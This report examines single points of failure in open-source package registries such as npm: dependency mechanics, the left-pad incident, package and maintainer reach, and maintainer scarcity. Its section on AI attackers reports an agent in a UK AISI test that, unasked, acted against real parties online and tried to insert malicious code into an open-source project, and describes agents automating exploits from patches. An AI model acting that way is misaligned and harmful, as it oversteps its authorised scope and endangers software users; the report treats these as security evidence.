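# Single points of failure in open-source software and the risk from AI attackers

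## How shared dependencies create single points of failure

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and build on. Most programmers rely on it heavily for common jobs, such as parsing a date or compressing a file, and write only the code particular to their own product. The existing code usually comes in packages, which are units of reusable code published under a name and version for other software to install. A program that uses a package depends on it. A registry stores and distributes a language's packages, as npm does for JavaScript and PyPI does for Python. npm is the largest registry. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that it had more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024.

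Packages depend on other packages, so a program relies on code that its developers never chose and often have never heard of. Engineers call these indirect dependencies transitive. A large share of the packages in a registry can end up depending on one package that does a routine but necessary job, and a single mistake or break-in there then affects all of them. Such a package is a single point of failure, which is any one package, account or system whose failure or compromise alone affects a large part of an ecosystem.

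### One installation, step by step

Suppose a developer uses npm to install a web application framework. npm is a package manager, a program on the developer's machine that fetches packages from a registry also called npm. The package manager records the framework and a version constraint in the project's manifest, a file that lists the project's direct dependencies.

Version numbers on npm have three parts. By convention, a maintainer raises the last part for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature and the first part for a change that may break programs built on the old version. When a developer adds a dependency, npm records a range of acceptable versions by default. For example, an entry made at version 1.2.0 accepts anything from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Requiring one exact version instead is called pinning. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source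 GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Decan and Mens that most version constraints accept compatible new releases automatically.

Next, npm selects the newest release that each version range allows, reads that package's manifest, and repeats the process for every package listed there until nothing is left to fetch. This installs far more packages than the developer named. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Express.js, a popular JavaScript web framework that brought in 47 other packages. The core of Spring, a web framework for Java, brought in ten. Someone who installs the same project a month later may also receive different code, even if nobody on the project has changed a line.

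To stop that drift, npm writes a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this file records the exact tree of packages so that teammates and automated systems install the same one. But as He and colleagues point out, only the application at the top of the tree benefits, because a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that depend on it. And whenever a developer regenerates the lockfile, npm again picks up new releases within the ranges.

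Some of a dependency's code may run before the application starts. Packages can include installation scripts, and until this year npm ran them automatically, with whatever access the developer had. In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's compromised credentials to publish a version of eslint-scope, a popular package for analysing JavaScript code, whose install script tried to send local files to a remote server. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, narrowed this route considerably. It runs dependencies' install scripts only where a project has explicitly allowed them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) by GitHub, which owns npm. Dependencies fetched straight from a Git repository or a web address now need the same kind of permission, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

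The new defaults don't change what packages can do once the application is running. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that JavaScript has no separation of privileges between packages. A package that only pads text with spaces has the same access to files and the network as the application's own code.

### The left-pad removal

The package left-pad consisted of 11 lines of code that added characters to the front of a piece of text until it reached a given length. In March 2016, its author, the programmer Azer Koçulu, lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the package name "kik" when the package registry npm decided to transfer the name to the company. On 22 March he removed all 273 of his packages from npm, including left-pad, and installations began to fail at a rate of hundreds per minute. npm reported that the failures spread from projects that used left-pad to projects that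 used those projects, and so on.

A developer named Cameron Westland published a functionally identical left-pad within ten minutes, but the errors continued. npm did not let him reuse the old version number, so his copy was version 1.0.0. Widely used tools, including the JavaScript compiler Babel, depended on left-pad through a small package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup after two and a half hours of disruption.

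The left-pad incident illustrates the danger even though it was not caused by planted code or a security weakness in the package. Harmful code would have reached the same developers by the same path, and most of them had presumably never decided to use left-pad. The incident also shows that a package's size is a poor indicator of its importance.

Removing a package from npm is much harder today. Once a package is more than 72 hours old, its owner can remove it only if no other package in the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single maintainer. Nobody can ever reuse the name and version number of a removed release. These rules don't stop a maintainer with publishing rights from releasing a new version, which other projects will receive if their manifests specify a version range that includes it.

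### Four places where control concentrates

The package is the most visible single point of failure. Zimmermann and colleagues measure a package's importance by its reach, the set of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. An attacker can exploit that reach without anyone's password by proposing a harmful change to the source code. If the maintainers accept the change without understanding it, they will publish the harmful code themselves.

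Maintainer accounts concentrate control differently. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a package's source code or the right to publish new versions of it, and on npm a person can have one right without the other. Whoever first publishes a package holds the publishing right and can grant it to others. At the time of Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the registry did not require any link between a published version and the public repository where developers work on the code. Someone who stole a publisher's login could therefore publish code that never appeared in the repository, where other developers might have noticed it. One account can also hold publishing rights to dozens of minor packages. The study therefore measures maintainer reach separately, as the combined package reach of everything one account can publish. Some accounts reached hundreds of thousands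 of packages.

A build pipeline is the set of automated systems that turn source code into a published package by testing, assembling and releasing it. *SoK* (Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who takes over the build machine and has it insert malicious code. The source code stays clean and the list of dependencies doesn't change, so a dependency map would not reveal the attack. Many projects share the same build tools and services, so one compromise can spread well beyond one project. Pipelines that publish automatically also need a credential for the registry, and attackers have more reason to steal one that stays valid for a long time. From around January 2027, GitHub plans to stop npm access tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly, and a person will have to approve those releases.

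npm packages also share a dependency on the registry itself, so one mistake there can affect many packages at once. On 6 January 2018, an automated filter linked a legitimate developer to a spammer who had copied the description of one of the developer's packages. A staff member then removed the developer's account and all 102 packages. Colleagues began to undo the mistake almost at once, but before they finished, other users had published new packages under eleven of the vacant names. npm's *Incident report* (2018) found all eleven harmless. Ten were exact copies of the missing code, and one contained text from the Bible. An attacker could have used the vacant names to send malicious code to everyone who depended on the originals. npm responded by blocking anyone except its own staff and the original publisher from reusing a deleted name for 24 hours.

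### Malicious updates and latent flaws

Left-pad disappeared, but the more serious failures involve harmful code that is present, and it matters a great deal whether someone put it there on purpose. A latent flaw is an accidental security weakness in released code, such as Log4Shell, which became public in 2021 and affected a Java logging package. A malicious update is a new version of a trusted package to which someone deliberately added harmful code, as happened with the JavaScript package node-ipc in 2022 and the compression tool xz in 2024.

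A latent flaw does no damage until an attacker works out how to exploit it in a particular application, and He and colleagues note that many flaws are hard to exploit. Malicious code, by contrast, can do damage as soon as it runs, and its author has usually tried to hide it.

Updating quickly brings in security fixes sooner, but it also brings in harmful releases sooner. If a project uses version 1.2.0 of a package and accepts newer compatible releases, it receives the fix for a flaw patched in 1.2.1 the next time it resolves its dependencies. This shortens the exposure window, the time during which a harmful version or an unpatched flaw can affect users. A project that pinned 1.2.0 stays exposed to the flaw until somebody changes the manifest. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply chain security for coding agents, calls a dependency stale when its declaration does not fetch the latest release,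 and counts staleness as a security risk because attackers exploit known flaws in old releases.

Now suppose that 1.2.1 comes from an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's login. The same version range delivers it just as quickly, because nothing in the version number distinguishes a fix from an attack. This time the projects that update promptly are the victims, and the one that pinned 1.2.0 is safe for the moment.

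No single rule about how quickly to update can handle both malicious releases and latent flaws. A waiting period before accepting new releases gives others time to spot a malicious one, but it also delays genuine fixes. Several package managers introduced such "cooldowns" in 2025 and 2026. Pinning direct dependencies can even increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with large dependency trees, according to He and colleagues. The more promising defences address the cause. Protecting accounts and build pipelines, and checking releases before they spread, helps guard against malicious updates. For latent flaws, someone has to find the weakness, fix it and get the fix installed, preferably before an attacker finds the same weakness.

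### Attacks that use AI

AI-assisted attacks, in which people direct the operation and use AI for some of the steps, are common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the AI company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Anthropic's models to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% had used them to move around inside a network they had already entered.

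In an autonomous attack, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) chooses and carries out most of the steps itself, whether or not anyone asked it to attack. Autonomy is a matter of degree. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, disrupted in November 2025, in which its model stole credentials and made tactical decisions while people intervened at a few key moments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 80–90% of the effort in a case from the same month was automated. That case counts as autonomous under the definition used here, although the report, published in February, says that no general-purpose AI system was known to have conducted a real attack from end to end.

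By the autumn that statement was out of date. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server, found by Google's threat analysts, on which a multi-agent system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google said attackers were now automating such work "without a human in the loop for the first time". *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic attack frameworks.

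These intrusions were into organisations' websites and networks, so they are not evidence that agents are tampering with packages. Google's discovery still matters for shared packages because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. If agents can turn fixes into attacks without human supervision, everyone who updates slowly has less time to install the fix before attacks begin.

Unsanctioned actions by an AI agent under test should not be counted as attacks in the wild. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which nobody had asked it to do. The agent acted autonomously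 in choosing its own steps, but the testers had deliberately opened internet access and disabled safeguards, and no criminal or hostile state was involved. The episode is evidence of what agents can do and will sometimes try, but not of how often attackers use them.

Version ranges, publishing rights and registries existed long before any AI system could exploit them, but AI may reduce the effort needed to do so. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Zorz's article that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, whereas AI agents can examine everybody closely. He is writing about organisations, but his argument seems to apply also to packages like left-pad, whose best protection may have been that nobody found them interesting. Defenders can also use agents to look for flaws before attackers find them.

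## Measuring how far one package or account reaches

When left-pad disappeared from npm in 2016, more than 5,000 packages depended on it directly or indirectly, which was over 2% of the registry at the time (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017, *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*). Anyone can make such a count, because packages publish their lists of dependencies and a program can join those lists into a map of the whole registry. Deciding what to count and interpreting the result are harder. Zimmermann and colleagues defined measures that cover accounts as well as packages, and their study of npm is still a good place to start.

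### Four measures

The map is a directed graph in which each package name is a point, with arrows from each package to the packages it directly depends on. Zimmermann and colleagues draw arrows only for regular dependencies, which npm installs together with a package. They leave out development dependencies, such as testing tools, which only the package's developers need.

They then define two measures for packages and two for maintainers. M(p) is the set of accounts that can publish new versions of a package p.

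- **Package reach**, PR(p), is the set of all packages that depend on p, directly or indirectly. The package p itself does not count.
- **Implicitly trusted packages**, ITP(p), is the set of all packages that p depends on, directly or indirectly.
- **Maintainer reach**, MR(m), is the union of PR(p) over every package p that the maintainer m can publish.
- **Implicitly trusted maintainers**, ITM(p), is the union of M(q) over every package q in ITP(p).

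A union counts each member once. If a package depends on three of m's packages, it adds one to m's reach, not three.

Reach and trust describe the same dependencies in opposite directions, since q is in ITP(p) exactly when p is in PR(q). Reach is most useful for deciding which packages to protect, and trust for deciding which to install. Averaged over a whole registry, |PR(p)| and |ITP(p)| are equal, because every direct or indirect dependency adds one to each total. The average therefore doesn't show how concentrated the dependencies are. Five packages that all depend on a sixth produce the same average as five dependencies scattered around the registry, but only the first arrangement has a single point of failure.

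### A worked example

Suppose a registry holds five packages. B and C depend on A, D depends on B, and E depends on C. Maintainer X can publish A, and maintainer Y can publish B and C. Other people publish D and E.

| Package | Package reach | Trusted packages | Trusted maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | none | none |
| B | D | A | X |
| C | E | A | X |
| D | none | A, B | X, Y |
| E | none | A, C | X, Y |

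The reach column has six entries and so does the column of trusted packages, which makes both averages 6/5, or 1.2.

Y owns twice as many packages as X but has half the reach. MR(X) is {B, C, D, E}, which is four packages. MR(Y) is the union of {D} and {E}, which is two. If one attacker controlled both accounts, the combined reach would still be four, because X's account already reaches everything that Y's does. (Strictly, the formula leaves out A itself, which X could also damage.)

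Y's account still needs protection, because an attacker could reach D and E through it even if X's account were perfectly secure. The attacker needs only one weak account, so overlap between accounts helps the defender much less than it might seem.

### The reach of several accounts together

Zimmermann and colleagues also asked how much of npm a small group of maintainers could affect if they colluded, or if someone took over all their accounts. A group's combined reach is the union of its members' reaches. Finding the group of a given size with the largest union is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Checking every group is infeasible because the 199,327 maintainers in the study form roughly 4 × 10⁸⁷ different groups of 20.

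The study therefore uses a greedy procedure. It starts with the maintainer who has the largest reach, then adds whichever maintainer reaches the most packages that the group does not yet reach, and repeats this second step.

The greedy procedure can miss the best group. Suppose we must choose two of three accounts, which reach the packages {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The greedy procedure takes the first account and can then add only one more package, for a total of five, while the other two accounts together cover all six. A classical theorem guarantees that the greedy group covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The best group of 20 must reach at least as many packages as the greedy group, so the procedure, if anything, makes npm look less concentrated than it was.

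### npm in April 2018

The data covered 676,539 packages, their 5,386,239 releases and 4,543,473 direct dependencies between packages, up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. Including indirect dependencies, it relied on about 80 packages, and about 40 maintainers could publish at least one of them. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, although 643 of them relied on more than a hundred.

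The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. About 24,500 packages reached at least ten others, up from about 9,500 in 2015. Zimmermann and colleagues report an average reach of about 230, which appears inconsistent with the average of 80 trusted packages. The two averages must be equal on the same graph, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting.

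Control over publishing was more concentrated still. The study found 391 maintainers, about 0.2% of the total, who each reached more than 10,000 packages. In 2015 there had been only 59, though part of the increase reflects npm's growth, since the threshold stayed at 10,000 while the number of packages rose. The greedy procedure found 20 maintainers who together reached more than half of the registry. Adding more accounts made little difference because they mostly reached packages that the first 20 already reached.

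Attackers can do serious harm through a package that is not among the very largest. In 2018 someone obtained publishing rights to the package event-stream and used them to distribute malicious code. In April of that year it had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many. By this measure, an attacker could have caused an incident at least as serious through any of those packages.

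### What vetting could achieve

Concentration also helps defenders, because protecting a few accounts or packages benefits many users. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated two programmes for doing this.

In the first, npm would vet the most influential maintainers by confirming their identities, training them in basic security and making sure they protected their accounts with measures such as two-factor authentication. The simulation removed each vetted maintainer from the count of maintainers a package's users have to trust. Vetting about 140 people cut the average count in half, and vetting about 600 brought it below five.

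In the second, npm would review the code of each new release of the most widely used packages before letting users install it. Covering 300 packages would halve the average number of unvetted packages that an installation relies on. Covering 1,500 would reduce it by a factor of 10, and covering 4,000 by a factor of 25.

These are small numbers for a registry of that size, with the 140 maintainers making up fewer than one in a thousand. But the simulation assumes that vetting works perfectly, and a vetted maintainer can still lose a login or mishandle an access token. Halving the number of people a package's users have to trust also doesn't halve the chance of an attack, since attackers can turn to the accounts that nobody has vetted. The results are therefore more useful for deciding where to begin than for estimating how much safer npm would become.

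The two programmes also differ in effort, since vetting a person is mostly a one-off job, whereas code needs reviewing again with every release. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that reviewing one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean checking over 100,000 changed lines, or around 250 lines per package. Reviewers would also need to know where the code will run, because some weaknesses matter only in a web browser and others only on a server. The study therefore suggests separate labels for packages vetted for each setting. But code review can catch accidental flaws, which identity checks and account security will not find.

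### Other registries

JavaScript is one of several languages whose software depends on a small number of packages. Decan and colleagues compared seven registries using data up to 2017. In every one, fewer than 30% of packages had any dependents, and a small share of those packages had most of the dependents. On npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, 6% of the packages with dependents accounted for more than 80% of all direct dependencies. The least concentrated registry was NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET platform, and even there 17% of the packages with dependents accounted for more than 80% of direct dependencies.

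The study also calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here, a value of 0 would mean that every package with dependents had the same number of them, and a value near 1 would mean that a single package had nearly all of them. The coefficient ranged from 0.77 for NuGet to 0.87 for npm in January 2017, and had risen in all seven registries over the previous five years.

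Those figures cover direct dependents only. To include indirect ones, Decan and colleagues propose the P-Impact Index, the number of packages that at least P% of the registry depends on, directly or indirectly. With P set to 5, the index was 99 for Rust's registry, which then had only 7,421 packages. The index rose most for Rust, npm and NuGet, and stayed nearly flat for RubyGems and for PHP's registry, Packagist. It is probably the best of these measures for tracking concentration over time, because its threshold grows with the registry.

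*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) examined Java dependencies using data from August 2024. It found that a few hubs, mainly testing frameworks and general-purpose utility libraries, supported most projects. The sampling method partly explains this result, because the study started with the 5,000 packages that had the most incoming dependencies and added those within two dependency links of them.

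*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. It measures how many packages a project depends on, not how far a package reaches. The table gives the averages.

| Registry | Language or platform | Direct dependencies | Indirect dependencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 |
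| Maven Central | Java | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Go Modules | Go | 7.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 |
| crates.io | Rust | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 |
| Packagist | PHP | 12.2 | 12.2 | 24.5 |
| Pub | Dart | 7.5 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 4.7 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| NuGet | .NET | 3.9 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PyPI | Python | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| CocoaPods | Swift and Objective-C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Arafat's main finding is that Java, not JavaScript, has the worst "amplification", meaning the number of indirect dependencies for each direct one. The average was 24.7 for Maven Central (Java) and 4.3 for npm (JavaScript). These averages exaggerate the gap, because the npm counts include development dependencies, which add to the direct dependencies and so tend to lower the ratio, and because a few extreme projects raise the Java average. The medians are much closer, at 4.0 for Maven Central and just under 1 for npm. Still,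 Java developers seem to see little of what they depend on. In the sample, about 93% of the packages in a Java project came in indirectly, and the number of direct dependencies poorly predicted the number of indirect ones.

Amplification describes what a project brings in and is weak evidence of how many projects depend on it. It therefore doesn't support Arafat's inference that a flawed Java package can affect over 24 times as many projects as depend on it directly. In the worked example, D has one direct and one indirect dependency, yet nothing depends on D.

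Samples of popular packages can also mislead, because many popular packages provide basic functions and have few dependencies. Reid and Kula (2025), in *Rethinking Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains*, traced the full dependency trees of npm's ten most depended-upon packages and found 216 packages, of which 115 listed no dependencies. This may help explain why Rust looks fragile in the 2017 comparison, which covered its whole registry, but restrained in Arafat's, which used its most downloaded packages.

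### Has concentration grown?

The reach of single packages clearly grew up to 2018, at least on npm, but the evidence since then is thinner. Mens and Decan (2024), in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package Registries*, report that between April 2017 and October 2024 the number of packages grew more than tenfold on npm and more than eighteenfold in Rust's registry. They take this as a sign that the fragility found in 2017 persists. That is plausible, but they did not measure concentration again, and growth in the number of packages is not enough to show it. If most new packages depend on very little, an old package can gain dependents every year while the share of the registry that depends on it shrinks.

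According to *showing our work* (2026), a blog post about PyPI, several of the most widely used Python packages each had between 90,000 and 200,000 direct and indirect dependents in May 2026, similar to the top npm packages in 2018. The average number of direct dependencies per npm package may not have grown since then. *How many dependencies an npm package and project has*, an undated page from a web-tools vendor, reports averages between two and three for four small samples, close to the 2.8 average in 2018. The samples were not strictly random, so this is weak evidence.

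According to the same page, nobody has recounted npm's implicitly trusted maintainers since 2018. This gap is serious because the account figures were the most alarming part of the original study. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) counts PyPI maintainers by who owns a project's repository, not by who can publish, so its figures are not comparable to the npm ones.

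A few known flaws also reach many packages. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) searched for published vulnerabilities in everything that about 1.08 million packages from a September 2023 snapshot depended on. They found that 21.6% of the packages inherited at least one. Of roughly 1,500 different flaws, 23 accounted for half of the 2.15 million cases in which a package inherited a flaw. Yet removing the 20 most common flaws everywhere would leave only about 16% of the affected packages free of known flaws, because each affected package inherits about nine on average.

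### What reach overstates and what it misses

A package's reach is the number of published packages that a problem in it could affect if all of them received the bad version and used the bad code. This is an upper bound, and the actual damage is likely to be much smaller.

One limitation is that Zimmermann and colleagues' graph connects package names and ignores versions, so it can overstate how far a package reaches. Such simplifications are common. The Rust graph in *CARDS* (2025), a collection of dependency graphs for researchers, uses only each package's latest version and disregards version constraints. Babel, for example, relied indirectly on exactly version 0.0.3 of left-pad. A harmful version 0.0.4 would not have reached Babel through that dependency, but left-pad's measured reach still includes Babel.

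For latent flaws, it also matters whether a program ever calls the flawed code. Mir, Keshani and Proksch tested this in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023), using about 3 million package versions from Maven Central. They resolved each version's dependencies and built a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. About 1.1 million versions had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Only 1.2% of those contained a chain of calls that could reach the vulnerable code, even though the researchers cautiously assumed that outside code might call any function not marked as private.

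The ranking of flaws changed too. One flaw was in a networking library that 142,177 package versions depended on, directly or indirectly, but only 90 of them could reach the vulnerable code. Another was in a less popular XML library with 47,820 dependent package versions, of which 1,438 could reach the flaw. By this test, the XML flaw should be fixed first, although counting dependents would put the networking flaw first. Mir and colleagues needed about two months to run the test on a server with two 64-core processors, which helps explain why most studies only count dependencies. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their counts may overstate exposure because they include flawed code that never runs.

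This correction doesn't apply to malicious updates, because harmful code can run as soon as a program loads the package, whether or not anyone calls a particular function. Reach is therefore a better guide to the risk from malicious updates than from latent flaws, although only people who install the harmful version before someone removes it are at risk. A package with very wide reach that is compromised for an hour may do less damage than one with less reach that stays compromised for months.

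Reach also counts every dependent equally, including the many packages that nobody uses. Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million package names from their snapshot, then discarded around 400,000 because the packages had left the live registry or were stubs marked as deprecated or malicious. Some dependencies are also unnecessary. Mens and Decan describe an experiment in which Soto-Valero and colleagues found they could remove 20% of the dependencies of a set of Java libraries. When they substituted the slimmed-down libraries in 988 projects, 81% still compiled and passed their tests.

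Reach can also be underestimated, because the upper bound holds only for the dependencies that are counted. The tool eslint-scope, which an attacker compromised in 2018, is mainly a development dependency. Its measured reach exceeded 100,000 packages only after Zimmermann and colleagues changed their definition to include direct development dependencies, and even then 347 other packages had greater reach. Counts can also miss code that has been copied from one package into another. Reid and Kula describe a popular package for styling terminal text whose developer copied two dependencies into it in 2021. The registry now lists the package as having no dependencies, although the copied code still runs.

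A package's reach can change without any action by its own maintainers. In the summer of 2015, a Perl package with more than 16,000 direct and indirect dependents began to rely on 11 additional packages. Each of those 11 must have gained thousands of dependents at once, then lost them about two months later when the list of dependencies changed back. An annual measurement could have missed this.

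The largest omission is probably software that nobody publishes in a registry, such as a bank's website or a hospital's booking system. Most of the harm to people would occur in these applications, but they don't count toward a package's measured reach. A package with few published dependents may still run inside thousands of private systems. Download counts capture some of this use, but they also rise whenever an automated build fetches the same package again.

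## Why critical packages have so few maintainers

A package's reach measures how much could go wrong if it failed, but not how many people maintain it. A large share of critical packages have one or two maintainers, though the exact share depends on what we count.

### Counting the people

Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security in August 2025, looked at the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads that month. About half had only one listed maintainer, meaning one account that could publish new versions. The share stayed about the same as he raised the download threshold, until he reached a billion. Only one of the ten packages above that level had a single maintainer.

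Census III, a 2024 study of the open-source software that companies use most, counted commits, the units in which developers record changes to a project. In 17% of the top 50 projects outside npm, one developer made more than 80% of the commits, and in 40% one or two developers did. For the previous census, the Linux Foundation reported that 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the code added to the top 50 packages, which is fewer than three developers per package. According to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026), a Reddit user did an informal count this autumn of who wrote every change to 23 core projects and found that 11 relied on one or two people.

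The third common measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) introduced a widely used way to estimate it, and *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes the steps. A program first identifies the experts on each file by looking at who created it and who has changed it most. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

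In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) calculated the truck factor of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. It was one for 57% of them, two for another 25%, and above five for fewer than 6%.

### Why the counts disagree

Suppose a package has ten files. Ana wrote eight of them years ago and rarely touches them now. Ben made 90 of last year's 100 commits, nearly all to the other two files. Ana, Ben and a friend who has since lost interest can all publish new versions.

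The package has three maintainers if we count publishing accounts, but only one, Ben, if we go by share of commits. The truck factor is also one, but that person is Ana, because eight files would have no expert without her. All three accounts, including the friend's, matter to an attacker who wants to publish a malicious update. Getting a bug fixed next week depends on Ben, while redesigning the package depends on Ana.

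So Bressers's figure of one half doesn't conflict with the 17% in Census III, which also covered different packages. A package with a single publishing account may even have a healthy team behind it, for instance if a company releases everything through one automated account.

Sources can also differ on how many people maintained the same project. Most secure websites relied on the encryption library OpenSSL when Heartbleed, a serious flaw in it, became public in 2014. Avelino and colleagues write that a single developer maintained OpenSSL until then, whereas Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, count four core developers, all volunteers.

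GitHub's contributor count is a poor measure of how many people maintain a project, since it includes everyone who ever made a change. Nadia Eghbal's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (Increment, 2019) gives the example of Fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps. It listed over 900 contributors, but four of them made more than 70% of the commits in 2018.

One developer can also look like several by committing from a work address, a private address and an old nickname. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, merged such identities across 5.87 billion commits, then counted how many developers it takes to cover half of the commits in each of 189.9 million projects. One developer was enough in 90.15% of projects before the merging and in 96.48% afterwards. Of the projects that had seemed to need at least two developers to cover half of the commits, 64% needed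 only one.

Most of these are presumably personal projects that nobody else uses, so 96% is not an estimate for critical packages. But it suggests that truck factors calculated from raw names are too high. Careless merging of identities makes them too low, and an earlier version of the same map had combined about 3 million identities into a single developer.

### Unpaid work and rising demand

Most maintainers are not paid for their work. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that about 12% could make a living from their open-source work. Tidelift channels money from businesses to maintainers, so it has an interest in the subject, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, one of Tidelift's earlier results fits the registry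 data quite well. FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid* reports that 44% of maintainers said they were the only person maintaining their project.

*Maintainer burnout is real* (Grams, Sonar) reports that almost 60% of maintainers in Tidelift's late 2022 survey had quit or considered quitting one of their projects. Their reasons included loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and too little pay (38%). In an earlier round of the survey, 68% of those who maintained many projects had considered quitting, compared with 59% overall (PR Newswire, *Survey Finds Many Open Source Maintainers Are Stressed Out and Underpaid*).

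More recent evidence on burnout comes from individual accounts. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* describes a study in which the psychologist Miranda Heath interviewed seven developers and analysed 57 documents from the community. A sample this small can show how burnout happens, but not how common it is. In OpenJS Foundation's *Burnout Is Real for Open Source Maintainers* (March 2026), John-David Dalton, who created the popular JavaScript package Lodash, talks about the pressure of maintaining it and about stepping back.

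Money would probably solve only part of the maintainer shortage. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* compares two surveys in which respondents consistently ranked other motives, such as learning or having an impact, above pay. Contributors often left because of a new job or family commitments. Funding programmes can pay for a maintainer's time, but they can't do much to retain someone who has lost interest.

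The work of maintaining a package grows with its number of users. In 2018, Godot, a popular game engine, claimed two core developers and received 9,471 bug reports and requests, about 182 a week. AI-written bug reports have since added to this load for many projects. In an ordinary market, rising demand would raise the price and draw in more producers. A free package has no price, and volunteers choose their own tasks, so it doesn't necessarily attract more labour as more people rely on it.

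Champion and Hill call the result underproduction, which means that a package's quality is low relative to its importance. They measured it in Debian, a Linux-based operating system whose volunteers collect and maintain packages from thousands of other projects. Quality was the speed at which bugs got resolved, adjusted for severity, and importance was the number of installations among about 200,000 computers whose owners had agreed to share the data. They ranked all 21,902 packages from lowest to highest on both measures and calculated

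U = log(importance rank ÷ quality rank).

A package with matching ranks scores 0. One that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality scores log 10, or about 2.3, and is underproduced. At least 4,327 packages, a fifth of the total, were underproduced by a margin that statistical uncertainty could not explain.

The measure is relative, so it would find underproduced packages even in a collection where every package was well maintained. Slow bug fixing is also not the same as weak security, and 12 of the 30 worst packages belonged to desktop environments rather than the hidden infrastructure that people usually worry about. Still, the study shows that volunteers' effort does not reliably go to the most widely used packages.

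### Why packages are hard to hand over

A maintainer who has had enough can in theory pass the package to someone else. In practice this often fails. Avelino and colleagues looked for projects in which every developer counted in the truck factor had stopped contributing for at least a year. They found 315, or 16% of their sample. Other developers took over in 128 of those, a survival rate of 41%, and in 86% of the rescues it was a single person. A rescued project therefore usually still depended on one person. In just over half of the rescues, everyone who took over had already contributed to the project before its key developers left. (The one-year rule produces some false alarms, since about 18% of the key developers had at some point taken a longer break and come back.)

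Of the 33 rescuers who answered a survey, 17 said they stepped in because they used the software themselves. Lack of time was the barrier they mentioned most, followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository, sometimes because the previous maintainers had disappeared. Anyone may copy open-source code and continue it under a new name, but existing users will keep installing the old package until they change their own dependencies.

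Some projects are left without a maintainer when their developer moves on. An engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of how companies manage open-source risk, had relied on a machine-learning labelling tool that nobody maintained after its developer graduated. Eventually the tool would install only with a list of exact dependency versions that the engineer happened to have kept on a personal computer.

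Handing over a package also requires trust, and a tired maintainer has to choose between carrying on alone and trusting someone they may never have met. Debian asks new developers to study a manual, find a mentor and meet an existing member who can confirm their identity, which is a lot to ask for a package with a few dozen lines of code. In the early years of npm, by contrast, common advice was to give commit access to anyone who proposed a change. Event-stream's author did roughly that in 2018, with the harmful result already mentioned. The attacker in the xz case earned the same kind of trust through a long period of useful work.

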